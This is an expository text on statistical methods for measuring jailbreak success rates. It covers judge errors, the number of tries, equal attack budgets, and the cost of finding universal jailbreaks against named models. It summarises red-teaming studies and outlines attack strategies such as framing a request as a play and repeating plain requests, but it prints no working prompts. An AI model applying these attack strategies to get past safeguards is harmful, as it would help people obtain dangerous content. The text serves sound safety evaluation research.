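False positives matter most when successes are rare. If 1% of replies are harmful, a judge that correctly flags 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones will flag almost 6% of all replies. About 85% of the flagged replies would be mistakes, even though the judge is about 95% accurate.

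### Correcting the rate

If we know the judge's error rates, we can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This correction turns both 60% and 46% back into 50%. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, applies the same correction because its judge flags too many violations. It reports the mechanically verifiable violations and the uncorrected estimate as its main results, and the corrected figures only as a sensitivity analysis. This is sensible because the correction can fail badly.

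The correction for judge error fails when the judge barely distinguishes harmful replies from harmless ones. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, a reported rate of 50% is corrected to 50%, but a reported rate of 53% is corrected to 80%. A three-point sampling error in the reported rate therefore becomes a 30-point error in the corrected rate. If the TPR and FPR are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about the true rate, and the formula divides by zero.

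The correction can also fail when the error rates come from different data. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) gives an example from image recognition, where two AI judges estimated how many images in a benchmark were mislabeled. Correcting their verdicts with error rates measured on other image sets gave estimates from 42% to 87%, depending on the set. Using error rates measured against human labels for the benchmark's own images gave 48%, fairly close to the 41% that people found directly.

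An impossible success rate is a useful warning that the error rates used in the formula may be wrong for the benchmark. For example, the error rates from the MLCommons judge's validation data give a negative success rate for the benchmark's attacks, so those error rates can't apply to the benchmark. *ScopeBench* limits the estimate to between 0% and 100%, which removes impossible values but can also hide the problem with the error rates.

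The formula applies to single replies. If a goal counts as achieved when the judge passes any one of thousands of replies, the chance of wrongly crediting that goal is far higher than the judge's false positive rate on one reply. Correcting a per-goal success rate with per-reply error rates would leave most of the bias in place.

### Four judges on the same replies

Some researchers use a simpler correction and multiply the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are right. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends this for judges that flag too much, but also notes that it can't restore harm that a judge missed. Its results show how large that omission can be. The researchers ran four judges on 596 replies that people had already labelled. Their published figures imply that people had marked 270 of the replies as harmful, and that the judges would have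 reported these rates:

| Judge | Replies marked harmful | After multiplying by precision |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 3% |
| People | 45% | |

The correction works for the HarmBench classifier, which missed only 2.6% of the harmful replies. It makes Phi's estimate worse and barely changes the two Qwen estimates, because these judges' main error was missing harmful replies. The three chat models were small and the researchers didn't tune their instructions, so the results don't represent what leading models can do. The results still show that a judge can have 94% precision, as Qwen2.5-7B did, and miss more than four fifths of the harmful replies.

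Precision also depends on how common harmful replies are, so researchers can't carry it over from one attack to another. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 has a precision of 95% if half the replies are harmful, but only 15% if 1% are.

Ready-made testing tools have the same problem. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, an open-source program that runs standard attacks on a model and scores the replies, mostly with fixed rules. They had a language model score the same replies. The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six categories.

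Disagreement between the two judges reached 97% in one category. Random guessing would produce disagreement only about half the time, so the judges must have been applying nearly opposite criteria. The choice of judge could shift the reported vulnerability scores by up to 33% in either direction.

### An audit that found judges near chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (ICML 2026) tested judges on replies produced by attacks. The researchers used 100 of HarmBench's 400 test requests on four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3 32B. They sent the plain requests repeatedly and also ran Best-of-N, PAIR, GCG and GCG-REINFORCE.

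People then rated 6,642 replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted any rating of 3 or more as harmful. This made 1,437 replies (about 22%) harmful and 5,205 harmless, although the paper swaps the percentages for the two groups.

To compare four automated judges, the researchers selected 2,746 of the replies so that half were harmful for each combination of model and attack, which means guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama's replies to plain requests and 58% of the larger Gemma's. Another judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's replies, depending on the attack, so a different threshold wouldn't have helped much.

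The judge's errors could change which attack looked best. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR, but it fell to the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision on that attack. This is good evidence that some of Best-of-N's apparent advantage came from judge errors. The exact ranking is less certain, because the correction assumes that each successful goal rests on one positive verdict. If the judge flagged ten replies for a goal, the chance that at least one is harmful may be much higher than the precision for a single reply.

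### What the audit left out

The researchers first scored every reply with a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, the judge that Souly and colleagues built to detect empty jailbreaks, and had people rate only the replies it marked as harmful. This saved a lot of work, since most attempts end in an obvious refusal. But it also means that the fine-tuned judge had already misclassified every harmless reply in the audit, so the accuracies were measured on a particularly hard subset.

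Suppose StrongREJECT marks 1,000 of 10,000 replies as harmful, and a second judge correctly recognises the other 9,000 as harmless but guesses at random on those 1,000. The second judge would be right on 95% of all the replies. If 22% of those 1,000 are harmful, as in the audit, it would flag about 110 harmful replies and 390 harmless ones, giving a reported ASR of 5% when the true rate is 2.2%. Calling this judge no better than a coin flip overall would therefore be misleading, but its high overall accuracy does not prevent a badly inflated ASR.

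The filter also prevents the audit from measuring how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because nobody read the replies it had marked as safe. The filter complicates another finding, that people's harm ratings did not rise as the attacks continued to optimise their prompts. The researchers acknowledge that it probably removed many early refusals, which would leave early replies that were already unusually harmful.

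The labels measured willingness to comply rather than usefulness. A response could count as harmful if the model had tried to help, even if its code wouldn't run, its instructions would fail, or it was incomplete and full of warnings. Even by this lenient standard, 78% of StrongREJECT's positive verdicts were wrong, so an audit that required usable answers would probably have confirmed fewer.

### An audit that found some judges reliable

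*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, from September 2026, reached a much more favourable conclusion. It compared six judges on two human-labelled sets of replies. The first has 400 replies, including refusals, from four models under five attacks. The second has the 330 non-refusals from GPT-4o mini that Huang and colleagues used to test their own judge, JailMeter.

JADES was the most accurate judge on both sets, at 92.3% and 95.2%, and it wrongly marked only 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attempts as successes. It divides a harmful question into weighted parts, finds the sentences in the reply that address each part, scores them, and combines the scores. StrongREJECT was second, at 89.5% and 93.0%, and the HarmBench classifier also did well.

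JADES's developers created the first set, so it may reflect their idea of success. JADES's result on the second set is better evidence because the developers of a rival judge created that set.

Accuracy was still an incomplete guide. A judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench was right on 85.5% of the second set, but a judge that marked every reply as a failure would have scored 78%, since only 73 of the 330 were successes. The published figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge found 55 of those successes and added 30 false ones. Its reported ASR would have been 26%, close to the true 22%, because the 18 successes it missed offset most of the false ones. But if its verdicts had been used to compile a list of working jailbreaks, over a third of the entries would have been wrong.

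### Why the two audits disagree

The HarmBench classifier makes a useful comparison because three audits used it:

| Audit | Replies that people labelled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* | 596 from the set HarmBench built to validate it | 90.1% |
| *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* | 400, including refusals | 88.3% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Only those StrongREJECT had marked harmful | 45% and 58%, plain requests to two models |

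Sampling probably explains much of the difference. The first two audits include refusals and other replies that are easy to classify. The third leaves out most of the easy harmless replies, and half of its test consists of harmless replies that StrongREJECT had already misclassified.

Sampling could reconcile StrongREJECT's two results. A judge with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 would have high accuracy on an ordinary test set. But if only 1.5% of the replies in an attack run were harmful, 22% of the judge's positive verdicts would be right, the same share that people confirmed in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. An attack that makes thousands of attempts could easily produce harmful replies that rarely.

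Differences in the definition of success can also affect a judge's accuracy. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts partial compliance and failed attempts to help as harmful. A judge that accepts only sufficiently complete answers, as JailMeter does, would appear to miss harm under that definition. The looser definition can't easily explain StrongREJECT's many false positives, though, because it should make positive verdicts easier to confirm.

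The two audits also used different versions of StrongREJECT. The favourable one used a 27-billion-parameter language model prompted with StrongREJECT's written scoring rules, while the other used a smaller model fine-tuned for scoring. The target models and attacks differed too. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether StrongREJECT is generally good or bad, and researchers still have to test it on each new attack they want to score.

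### Why a panel of judges may not help

A majority vote among several judges can reduce these errors if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But judges that learned from similar data tend to make the same mistakes, and voting doesn't correct a mistake that most of the judges share.

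*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this by measuring how strongly its four judges agreed about each reply. If a fraction p of the judges mark the reply as harmful, the agreement score is:

agreement = 1 + p log<sub>2</sub> p + (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

The agreement score is 1 if all the judges agree and 0 if they split evenly. On several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong by human standards. The average of the judges' scores had no clear relationship with people's ratings either.

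The researchers also measured each judge's accuracy when the other three were all wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, each judge's accuracy would be about the same as usual, but one judge's fell from 54% to 17%.

Disagreement between judges is still useful for choosing which replies people should read. Agreement isn't a good reason to skip the rest, particularly if all the judges tend to make the same mistake, such as accepting confident nonsense. Erez and colleagues used a third language model as a referee and found that replacing Garak's rules raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. They report that human labels supported the referee's reliability. Without such a check, the improvement might only show that language models agree.

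Another option is to use only requests that are easy to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a set of 41 such requests, on which the judges averaged 70% accuracy. This makes the score easier to trust but changes what it measures, because subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence. A model could do well on the easy requests and still fail on the ones left out.

### Having people check both kinds of verdict

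In an audit, people need to read some of the replies that the judge marked as failures as well as some it marked as successes. Timm, Struppek and colleagues did this in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tested whether leading models would help with mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks. Their automated scoring required a reply to be compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed. Five members of their red team labelled 600 replies after practising on ten shared examples and discussing their disagreements. Judged by these labels, the scoring wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

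Those percentages depend on how the team chose the replies. For the two more vulnerable models, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the team deliberately took similar numbers of passing and failing replies. People confirmed 188 of the 194 that had passed (97%), but also found 58 successful jailbreaks among the 206 that had failed (28%).

With a sample like this, the researcher has to weight the two groups by their size in the full run. If q is the share of all replies that pass, p is the share of passing replies that people confirm, and m is the share of failing replies that people find harmful, then:

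true rate = q × p + (1 − q) × m

Suppose 10% of replies pass in a full run. If the sampled replies are typical of that run, the true rate is about 35%:

0.10 × 0.97 + 0.90 × 0.28 = 0.35

Using the published error rates in the earlier correction would give only about 10%, because failing replies made up half of the sample but 90% of this hypothetical run. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring may have missed jailbreaks, which makes their counts for the vulnerable models conservative. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, people found no missed jailbreaks in 200 randomly chosen replies.

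The team also rechecked the 84 replies where the scoring and the first human label differed. The reviewers didn't know either verdict, so they couldn't favour one side, and they changed 18 of the labels. But nobody rechecked the other 516 replies, so any error shared by the scoring and the human label stayed in the data. The recheck could therefore only make the scoring look better. Rechecking a random sample of those 516 as well would have avoided this.

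An audit with a random sample can use a simpler correction. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends prediction-powered inference, which measures the judge's bias on a small labelled sample and removes it from the result for the full run. In its basic form:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all replies + (people's rate − judge's rate, both on the sample)

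Suppose the judge marks 30% of 5,000 replies as harmful. On a random sample of 400 of them, it marks 31% and people mark 23%. The judge's rate is 8 points too high on the sample, so the corrected rate for all 5,000 is 30 − 8, or 22%. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, but a sample of 15 replies would usually include no successes if the true rate were 1%.

The correction is still necessary when a judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a judge with "substantial agreement" produced a difference between groups that looked highly significant but was entirely false. Agreement summarises how many errors a judge makes, but even a few errors can distort a comparison if they fall mostly on one group.

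People also have trouble spotting rare successes. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people looked for a particular kind of cell in medical images. When only 10% of the images showed it, the average person missed it in more than half of those images, and combining more people's votes made the result worse. If jailbreak auditors behave similarly, showing them a higher share of likely successes and weighting the results afterwards should work better than showing them long runs of refusals.

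### Error rates for each attack and model

A judge's overall error rates can hide differences that distort a comparison, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting its performance separately for each target system and attack. Timm and colleagues found that their scoring missed 24.7% of successful jailbreaks on Gemini and 23.0% on Grok, so misses are unlikely to explain a large difference in success rates between those two. But it missed 33.3% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so comparing raw success rates between those subjects would make the biology safeguards look stronger than they were.

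Estimating a judge's error rates in detail takes many labels. Timm and colleagues' scoring marked none of 20 failed biology attempts as successes, but with so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs up to 16%. Testing five attacks on four models gives 20 combinations, so 100 labels for each would take 2,000 labels. If that is too many, the researcher can put most of the labels into the combinations that the main comparison depends on.

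### A separate judge and several positives

The final judge should be separate from any judge that guided the attack, because the attack has already selected replies that the guiding judge scores highly. The two judges also need to make different mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated an experiment in which one classifier chose the most promising reply and another decided whether it was a success. Using the final judge for both jobs raised the ASR only modestly. This may mean that selection added few errors, but it may also mean that the two classifiers shared errors, since the original researchers had trained both in the same way on similar data.

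It also helps to collect several positive verdicts for each goal instead of stopping at the first, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends. If each verdict has a 22% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k positives is a real success is:

P(at least one real success) = 1 − 0.78<sup>k</sup>

If each positive independently has a 22% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct rises to 71% with five positives and 92% with ten. But if the same odd phrase misled the judge every time, all ten may be the same mistake. The researcher should therefore choose replies that differ from one another and have a person read them, since one confirmed reply is enough to show that the attack achieved its goal.

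## How many tries count as one success?

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate depends on how many tries the attacker had and how the researcher combined the results.

### One log, several success rates

Suppose a red teamer writes a two-page play with a gap for the request, and uses it to ask the chatbot for fake reviews of five businesses. The chatbot's replies vary, so the red teamer sends each version four times and records whether it writes usable reviews:

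| Fake reviews of | Try 1 | Try 2 | Try 3 | Try 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A restaurant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A hotel | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A plumber | No | No | No | Yes |
| A dentist | No | No | No | No |
| A school | No | No | No | No |

Each counting rule gives a different result and describes a different attacker:

| Counting rule | Result | Attacker it describes |
|---|---|---|
| First try only | 20% (1 of 5 goals) | Someone who loses their account after one failure |
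| Per attempt | 35% (7 of 20 tries) | Many people who each send one request |
| At least two of four tries | 40% (2 of 5 goals) | Someone who wants a prompt that will work again |
| Any of four tries | 60% (3 of 5 goals) | A patient attacker who recognises a good answer |
| All goals with one prompt | Not achieved | Someone who wants a reusable tool |

If the tries are independent repeats, the first two rules estimate the same thing, and the per-attempt figure is more precise because it uses more data. The two rules measure different things when each try is adjusted based on earlier refusals, because later tries are then more likely to succeed than the first.

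The number of tries per success measures the attacker's effort. If the red teamer had stopped working on each goal at the first success, the log would contain 15 tries and three successes, or five tries per goal achieved.

### What repetition does to a small chance

Let p be the chance that one try succeeds. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and K independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>, so:

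P(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392. The chance of at least one false positive from the judge grows in the same way.

Goals differ in difficulty, so the success rate for a whole test is the average of this formula over the goals, each with its own p:

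ASR after K tries = average over goals of [1 − (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>K</sup>]

Putting the average p into the formula instead can give a badly wrong answer. In each of these three sets of goals, a single try succeeds 20% of the time on average:

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for every goal | 20% | 89% | 100% |
| 39% for half the goals, 1% for the rest | 20% | 54% | 82% |
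| 100% for a fifth of the goals, 0% for the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Repeated tries help an attacker only with goals where a try sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Readers therefore can't judge from the single-try success rate alone how well the safeguard would hold up against someone who keeps trying.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the "chance of a break within one attempt" for attacks seeking help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 this was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If every goal were equally difficult and tries were independent, at least one of 100 tries would succeed for 99.7% of goals against Gemini and 76% against GPT. If attacks always succeeded for a few goals and never for the rest, the rates would stay at 5.7% and 1.4%. Readers can see which case is closer to the truth if the developer publishes the rates at 1,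 10 and 100 tries in the model's system card, the safety report released with the model.

One log of independent repeats can supply all three rates. If c of n tries at a goal succeeded, the chance that K of those tries, picked at random, include a success is:

1 − C(n − c, K) ÷ C(n, K)

Here C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K things from n. For a goal with two successes in 100 tries, the estimate for 10 tries is 19%. The researcher averages these estimates over the goals. The estimate doesn't work for an attack that adapts as it goes, because the order of its tries matters.

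### The best of 392 replies against one

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison that counted success differently for each attack. Generation Exploitation had a reported success rate of 89% on requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG's automated search. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Its developers drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, used a scoring model to choose the best of the 392, and checked whether that reply was a success. They ran GCG for 500 steps on each request but drew only one reply, to the final version of the prompt.

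A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would almost certainly succeed at least once in 392 replies, so the 58-point gap doesn't show that Generation Exploitation is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging a new treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. They suggest a fairer test that would also give GCG 392 tries, using 392 of the 500 prompts it produced along the way.

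They also tested whether the settings mattered, using two sizes of Llama 2 and the same 100 requests. This time they drew 49 replies under each of the 49 settings, to compare repeated tries under one setting with single tries. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under all settings except the most random ones. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose as the settings became more random.

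More randomness lowered p, the chance of success, for many requests but raised it from almost zero to slightly above zero for others. The average barely changed, but many more requests could succeed if someone kept asking. The high success rate therefore came from combining random settings with many tries. The original claim that some settings make a single reply more dangerous was mostly wrong.

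### Asking plainly, many times

A jailbreak that gets 50 tries should have to beat the plain request repeated 50 times. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the harmfulness of the 160 prompts used in a large comparison of jailbreaks. In that comparison, each of the 17 jailbreaks got about 50 tries per prompt, but each plain prompt got only one. Llama 2 7B complied with 31% of the plain prompts on that single try.

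Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain prompt to the same model 50 times with very random sampling. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the five-point difference means little, and some of the prompts were harmless, which would inflate both rates. But the result removes most of the evidence that the elaborate attacks worked better than repeating the plain prompt. Best-of-N would be a stricter baseline than plain repetition.

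Repetition alone achieved much less in a recent test. Timm and colleagues sent 360 plain requests about weapons and cyberattacks to each of four 2026 models, trying each request ten times. At least one of the ten replies passed their scoring for 15 requests to Grok 4.5, one to Gemini 3.1 Pro, one to GPT-5.6 Sol and none to Claude Fable 5. Their scoring required detailed answers and they allowed fewer tries, so better safeguards don't explain the whole drop from 83%. Still, repetition reached only 4% of goals on Grok and under 1% on Gemini, so it can't account for the jailbreaks they found that worked on more than 75% of a subject's goals.

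Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for comparing two success rates meaningfully. First, the quantities that the rates estimate must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence. Second, each rate must validly measure its quantity, and whether it does depends on the goals and the judge. A best-of-392 rate and a single-reply rate fail the first condition even if the judge never makes a mistake. Researchers often can't fix this afterwards, because they would need the result of every try, and many studies don't record it.

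### Equal budgets

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, gave eleven attacks the same maximum number of calls to the target model. They write ASR@B for the share of requests on which an attack succeeds within B calls. The ranking of two familiar attacks depended on both the budget and the target:

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B, 5 calls | Llama 3.1 8B, 100 calls | GPT-4o, 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
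| TAP | 60.5% | 91.5% | 85.0% |
| Best-of-N | 43.5% | 96.0% | 54.5% |

TAP's rewritten prompts did better against Llama at first, but Best-of-N's random changes kept producing new successes. With 200 requests tested, TAP's 17-point lead at five calls is very unlikely to be chance. Best-of-N's lead at 100 calls is nine requests, or 4.5 points. If the two results were independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be about 4.7 points, slightly more than the lead. Pairing the results by request could give a more precise estimate.

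He and colleagues chose calls to the target as the budget because every attack without access to the model's weights has to make them, and anyone can count them. Providers also limit how many requests a customer can send and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful ones. An attacker who expects to be cut off after five calls should prefer TAP against this Llama model, even though its success rate is slightly lower at 100 calls.

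Counting only calls to the target leaves out other resources an attack uses. In a separate test on GPT-5 with a limit of 20 target calls, TAP succeeded on 50% of requests and Best-of-N on 7%. But TAP made an average of 45 calls per request to the model that wrote its prompts, while Best-of-N made none. He et al. report these calls separately because an attacker may be able to run their own model freely but have little access to the target. They acknowledge that their budget also omits the length of the prompts, the provider's prices and the human work of writing templates. One set of eight handwritten templates succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests across five models with at most eight calls per request, but that count excludes the work of inventing the templates.

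The average number of calls used can also mislead, because a request that never succeeds counts as having used the full budget. With a limit of 100 calls, an attack that succeeds on the first call for half the requests and never for the rest averages 50.5 calls, almost the same as the average of 50 for an attack that always succeeds on the fiftieth call. A plot of success rate against call budget distinguishes the two attacks.

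### Jailbreaks that work only sometimes

An attacker who wants to share or reuse a prompt needs it to work more than once. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured this reliability separately from occasional success. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful questions, then collected ten replies from each of 20 models to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. A judge scored every reply from 0 to 1. For each model, they call the average of a prompt's ten scores its strength and the highest score its success.

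A prompt that gets one perfect harmful answer and nine refusals has a success of 1 but a strength of only 0.1. If a researcher draws only one reply, the prompt will look useless nine times out of ten and perfect the other time. Angell and colleagues therefore argue that a single reply is too unreliable for judging a prompt. They cite evidence that GPT-4's replies varied even with the randomness setting turned off, so turning it off may not solve the problem. They also found that a prompt's strength on one model helped predict whether it would work on another, especially when the two models represented text in similar ways.

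*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) reports that attack success rates fall by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt has to succeed on more than one attempt. That drop matters a great deal to someone buying a prompt from a stranger, but less to an attacker who needs only one document and can discard the failures.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

When almost every system eventually fails, the share of systems broken no longer distinguishes strong safeguards from weak ones. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which every system failed, but the time needed varied widely. For some models, the time needed to jailbreak them rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Expert time is a natural unit for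 manual attacks, though it depends on the expert.

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI measure the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in dollars. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the goals in at least one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, 63 were universal for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost an average of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Of 500 combinations chosen by an experienced red teamer, 385 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini, so an expert would probably pay much less.

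FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested". The technical report doesn't support this. Its definition of a universal jailbreak requires success in only one subject, and the researchers found none for Grok 4.5 in biology. The announcement also gives $24 as the cost for Grok in cybersecurity, apparently the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker would spend $206 to find and confirm a single jailbreak.

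That second estimate multiplies three quantities:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before a success × attempts per candidate

The attacker in this calculation first tries each candidate jailbreak on eight goals and drops it unless it works on at least four. Survivors get a longer test, for 103 attempts in all, to confirm that they are reliable. Finding a universal chemical jailbreak for Gemini this way costs an estimated $307, compared with about $3,300 if the attacker runs the full test on every candidate. Changing these assumptions altered the dollar figures but not the ranking of the models. The figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes them as a measure of difficulty rather than a market price.

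Timm and colleagues adjust the estimate for near-duplicates, since ten jailbreaks may be ten versions of one idea. They measure the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring techniques common to all candidates. If n equally effective jailbreaks all overlap by the same amount ρ, their effective number is:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

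Ten jailbreaks with an overlap of 0.5 count as about 1.8 successes, which raises the estimated number of tries per success by a factor of 5.5. Discounting for overlap is a reasonable way to estimate how many separate weaknesses a developer has to fix. It is less convincing as a way to estimate an attacker's effort, because an attacker who draws candidates at random from the same pool will find one of ten near-copies as quickly as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks.

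### Which tries belong in the count

Dropping failures can raise a success rate without any change to the attack. Suppose 100 requests produce 30 successes, 30 refusals and 40 errors from a filter that blocks requests before they reach the model. The success rate is 30% if the blocked requests count and 50% if they don't. The higher figure describes the model without its filter, but customers can only attack the model with the filter in place. Such blocks can be common. When Timm and colleagues sent GPT-5.6 Sol their plain biology requests, the provider's system blocked at least 80% of them before the model answered.

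He and colleagues count refusals, blocked replies and failed generations as calls, along with the exploratory calls that some attacks make before the main attempt. They count each reply in a batch separately. Without these rules, an attack could make 200 practice calls and still count as succeeding on the first official try.

A model with its randomness turned off will usually give the same reply each time it receives the same prompt, so repeating a fixed prompt adds rows to the log but very little evidence. He and colleagues therefore try each fixed template once and don't repeat templates to reach 100 calls. If an attack has only eight templates, its result at eight calls is also its result at 100.

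Stopping at the first success saves money and doesn't affect the share of goals achieved within the budget, but it distorts the per-attempt rate. Suppose one goal succeeds on 50% of tries and another on 1%, for an average of 25.5%. If the researcher stops at the first success or after 100 tries, the easy goal will take about two tries on average and the hard one about 63. Dividing total successes by total tries then gives about 2.5%, a tenth of the true average. The researcher can avoid this by making the same number of tries for every goal.

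### Fresh goals and grouped intervals

A researcher who tests many attacks and reports the best one will usually overstate how well it works. Suppose 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 30%, and the researcher tries all of them on 50 goals. If their results vary independently, the highest-scoring attack will score about 42% on average. On 50 new goals, that attack would probably score around 30%. The same thing happens when someone adjusts a single attack 20 times and keeps the best version.

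The choice of attack makes a large difference even without luck. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reproduced 30 attacks in one test setup and found that the success rate against the same model could range from 0% to 94%, and that the best strategy differed between models. A researcher therefore has good reason to search for the best attack on each model, but should report its success rate on goals not used in the search.

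Timm and colleagues partly do this. In each subject, a candidate has to work on at least four of eight goals, then on at least 12 of 24 different ones. A jailbreak with a true success rate of 30% has a 19% chance of passing the first stage but a 3% chance of passing the second. The last stage uses all 72 goals in the subject, which apparently include the 32 from the earlier stages. Reporting the result for the other 40 separately would remove any remaining advantage from selection.

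Confidence intervals should also treat the goal as the unit. Suppose a researcher makes 50 tries at each of 100 goals and 20% of the tries succeed. Treating the 5,000 tries as independent gives a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points. But if 20 goals always succeed and 80 always fail, the extra 49 tries per goal add no information, and the margin for goals of this kind is about 7.8 points.

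A bootstrap grouped by goal handles this without requiring an estimate of how similar the tries are. The researcher draws 100 goals at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all the tries for each one. They recalculate the rate, repeat the procedure thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. When comparing two attacks, the researcher should use the same goals for both in each draw. For their success curves, He and colleagues use a similar bootstrap that resamples whole requests. The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from the choice of goals, so it can't correct for a biased judge or an unfair budget.

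### What a clean result shows

Counting errors can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Suppose a red team writes 72 scenarios, runs each one ten times, and never gets past the safeguard. With no successes in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true rate r comes from solving (1 − r)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives about 3 ÷ n. The result depends on what counts as a trial:

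3 ÷ 720 runs ≈ 0.4%

3 ÷ 72 scenarios ≈ 4%

The first limit applies to the average success rate on those same 72 scenarios, where every run is new evidence, and the second applies to other scenarios of the same kind. If the safeguard failed every time in 4% of all such scenarios, a random set of 72 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them, however often the team ran each scenario. With no successes, the team can't tell how much the outcome depends on the scenario, so 4% is the safer figure for a general claim about the safeguard.

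Even at the lower limit, a 0.4% chance of success per try, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once if the tries are independent.

Timm and colleagues apply the same rule to jailbreak candidates. None of their 1,000 random combinations was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of such combinations are. From this they conclude, with 95% confidence, that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,200 in each subject. But their formula gives an average cost, and some attackers will spend less. If 0.3% of candidates worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100, for less than a third of the average cost.

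Their clean result also covers only universal jailbreaks. A candidate that worked on three of the eight screening goals would have counted as a failure, even though it gave the attacker three answers. Scoring errors could hide some universal jailbreaks too. The automated scoring had a 23.6% miss rate, so a jailbreak that worked on 90% of goals would score about 69%, below the 75% cutoff.

These limits apply only to the attacks that were tried. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly adjust a prompt in response to the target, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them on so many goals would cost too much. They note that such methods can be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that its result for the two strongest models is "not a certificate of safety". The patched KataGo won 1,600 straight games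 against the pass attack, which puts that attack's win rate below about 0.2%, but KataGo still lost to the cyclic attack.

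## Would the attacker have been worse off without the evasion?

A jailbreak can produce a useful answer without giving the attacker anything new. Suppose the chatbot writes fifty convincing fake reviews when the attacker presents the request as part of a play. If a rival chatbot would have written them in response to a plain request, the attacker is no better off, though the developer still has a failed safeguard to fix.

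Uplift, the attacker's gain over other available tools, is the difference between two results:

uplift = best result with the evasion − best result without it

The results with and without the evasion have to come from the same kind of attacker, with the same task and the same amount of time. Suppose an attacker can produce 45 passable reviews in an hour with the jailbroken chatbot, 44 with the rival chatbot and 10 by hand. The uplift is one review if the rival is available and 35 if it isn't. An attack success rate can't measure this uplift, because it covers only the attempts that used the evasion.

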